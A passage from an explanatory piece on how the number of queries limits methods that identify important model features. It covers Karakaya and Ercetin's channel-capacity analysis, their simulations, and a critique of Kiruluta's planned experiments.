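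The number of experiments also limits what any such method can find. In *The Query Channel*, Karakaya and Ercetin (2026) studied methods that explain a model by masking random features of its input and observing the output. They treated each query as a message through a noisy channel. Identifying which k of d features matter takes log₂(d choose k) bits, and each query supplies a limited number of bits. If the queries supply too few bits in total, no method can reliably identify the right features, however much computation it uses.

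For a linear measurement with Gaussian noise, the information is at most

½ log₂(1 + signal variance / noise variance)

bits. If the signal variance is three times the noise variance, that is one bit. Finding five heads among 1,024 takes about 43 bits, so it needs at least 43 such measurements. Finding 358 takes about 951. Cleaner measurements lower both numbers, but the longer list still needs about 22 times as much information.

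A practical solver can fail even with enough information. In a simulation with 12 features, two of which mattered, Karakaya and Ercetin tried every possible pair and reliably found the right one with a number of queries near the predicted limit. Lasso, the sparse regression method used to find the mathematics heads, needed more queries, and ordinary regression needed more still. Karakaya and Ercetin also divided a photograph into segments and used 300 queries to find those that mattered. The explanation was accurate with a few large segments but became inaccurate as the number of segments approached the number of queries, which shows why asking for a more detailed list can make it less reliable. These are small tests of input features, so they don't establish how many queries a language model would need.

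Kiruluta's planned experiments would provide some of the missing evidence. The plan is to run the full model, define a reference support by each part's contribution or by ablation, and measure how accurately the solver recovers it with different numbers of measurements. A good match with an ablation-based reference would be evidence that the recovered support identifies parts the model needs. But the plan includes no test of interpretability. Its baselines are the full model and methods for pruning, prompt compression and activation thresholding (such as CATS and TEAL). None of them uses a learned gate, so the experiments would not test the comparison with "opaque learned gates" even if they succeeded.
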